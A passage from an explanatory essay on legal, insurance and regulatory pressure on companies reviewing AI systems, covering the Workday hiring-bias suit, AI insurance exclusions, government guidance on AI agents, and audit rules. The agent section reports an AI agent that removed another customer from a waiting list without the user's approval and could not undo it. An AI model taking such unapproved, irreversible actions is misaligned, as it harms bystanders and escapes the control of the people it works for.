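Courts may put pressure on companies sooner than regulators do. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicant Derek Mobley claims that the hiring software Workday sells to employers discriminated against him and others. In July 2024 the court let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, according to Seyfarth. In May 2025 it allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join an age discrimination claim, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar at that stage was low.

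More than 15,000 people have joined the case against Workday. In November 2026 the company asked the judge to break up the group, and a hearing is due on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" and that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features. Workday also says that only 112 of the roughly 600 employers involved had switched one on, and that applicants described the same outcomes at employers that had not. The court has not ruled on these points.

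If Workday wins with that argument, employers will have more reason to check a feature before switching it on. If it loses, vendors will have more reason to test their features, but their customers may have less reason to check them. In the example of the two rival insurers, a ruling that cut each insurer's share of the harm from 60% to 30% would make both rush again.

Colorado's law partly avoids this problem by dividing responsibility for discrimination according to each side's fault, so an employer whose hasty review missed a defect would still bear its share. The law also voids contract terms that make one side pay for the other's discrimination, with an exception that protects developers when a customer uses a system in a way the developer never intended. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers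 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### Liability insurers back away

A company that expects insurance to pay for an AI failure has less reason to prevent one. Since January 2026, US liability insurers have been able to use three standard clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The clauses are optional, and in July nobody knew how many insurers would adopt them. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for insurance that protects directors and professionals, and it applies even to a company's own AI policies and procedures (Insurance Journal (2026)).

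Under the exclusions, a company could lose cover for some losses because a vendor switched on a bundled drafting function. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* notes that the definitions don't distinguish a company's internal AI tools from services it gets from others. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) lists cyber, professional and directors' policies that might still cover some AI losses.

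When an insurer excludes AI risks from a policy, the company bears more of the cost of a failure, which should encourage careful review. But this works only if the people who want the release know about the exclusion, and insurance renewals usually go to the finance or legal department. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers might charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them. Charging more could work better if the price depended on test results, because the head of claims would see a saving from the longer test.

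### Advice on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists security measures that organisations should have in place before introducing an agent. The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks and expanding gradually. They also want a human to approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. Cybersecurity Dive quotes their advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

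The Australian agency addressed the subject again in August, after an agent carried out a user's request partly by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it (Australian Signals Directorate (2026)). The agent would have passed a test that checked only whether it completed its task, so the insurer's testers would also have to check what else an agent had changed.

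The guidance is not law, so an executive in a hurry can ignore it. But it may help a security tester who has to explain a delay, because the tester can cite six government agencies instead of a personal opinion.

### Does regulation change what reviewers do?

There is little direct evidence yet, partly because the EU has postponed its rules and Colorado repealed its own before they took effect. New York City has required employers since 2023 to get an independent bias audit before using certain hiring tools. Fines can reach $1,500 a day per violation, but Mills reports that a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found problems with the city's enforcement. That makes the law a poor test of what a well-enforced rule would do.

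Federal guidance for banks did not stop JPMorgan's reviewers from approving a flawed risk model. However, Deng and colleagues found that more companies tested regularly for fairness from 2023 onward, as interest in AI regulation grew. Companies were also using much more AI by then, so they may have tested more anyway.

Businesses often object that regulation mostly produces paperwork. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained for the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no estimate of compliance costs and had given companies little time to prepare. Consumer groups asked for stronger rules at the same hearing, according to EPIC.

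The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules, but paperwork can seriously weaken a review. Suppose a new law adds six hours of forms to each of the insurer's 40-hour security tests, and the team gets no extra time. The file gets longer, but the time left for attacking the system falls from 25 hours to 19.

A regulator can reduce this problem by asking for evidence that the company needs anyway. Colorado requires deployers to keep records for three years. An investigator could pick twenty rejected job applicants, ask for the system logs and check how long each reviewer had the application open and how often reviewers disagreed with the ranking. Faking those logs would be much harder than writing a policy that promises careful human review.
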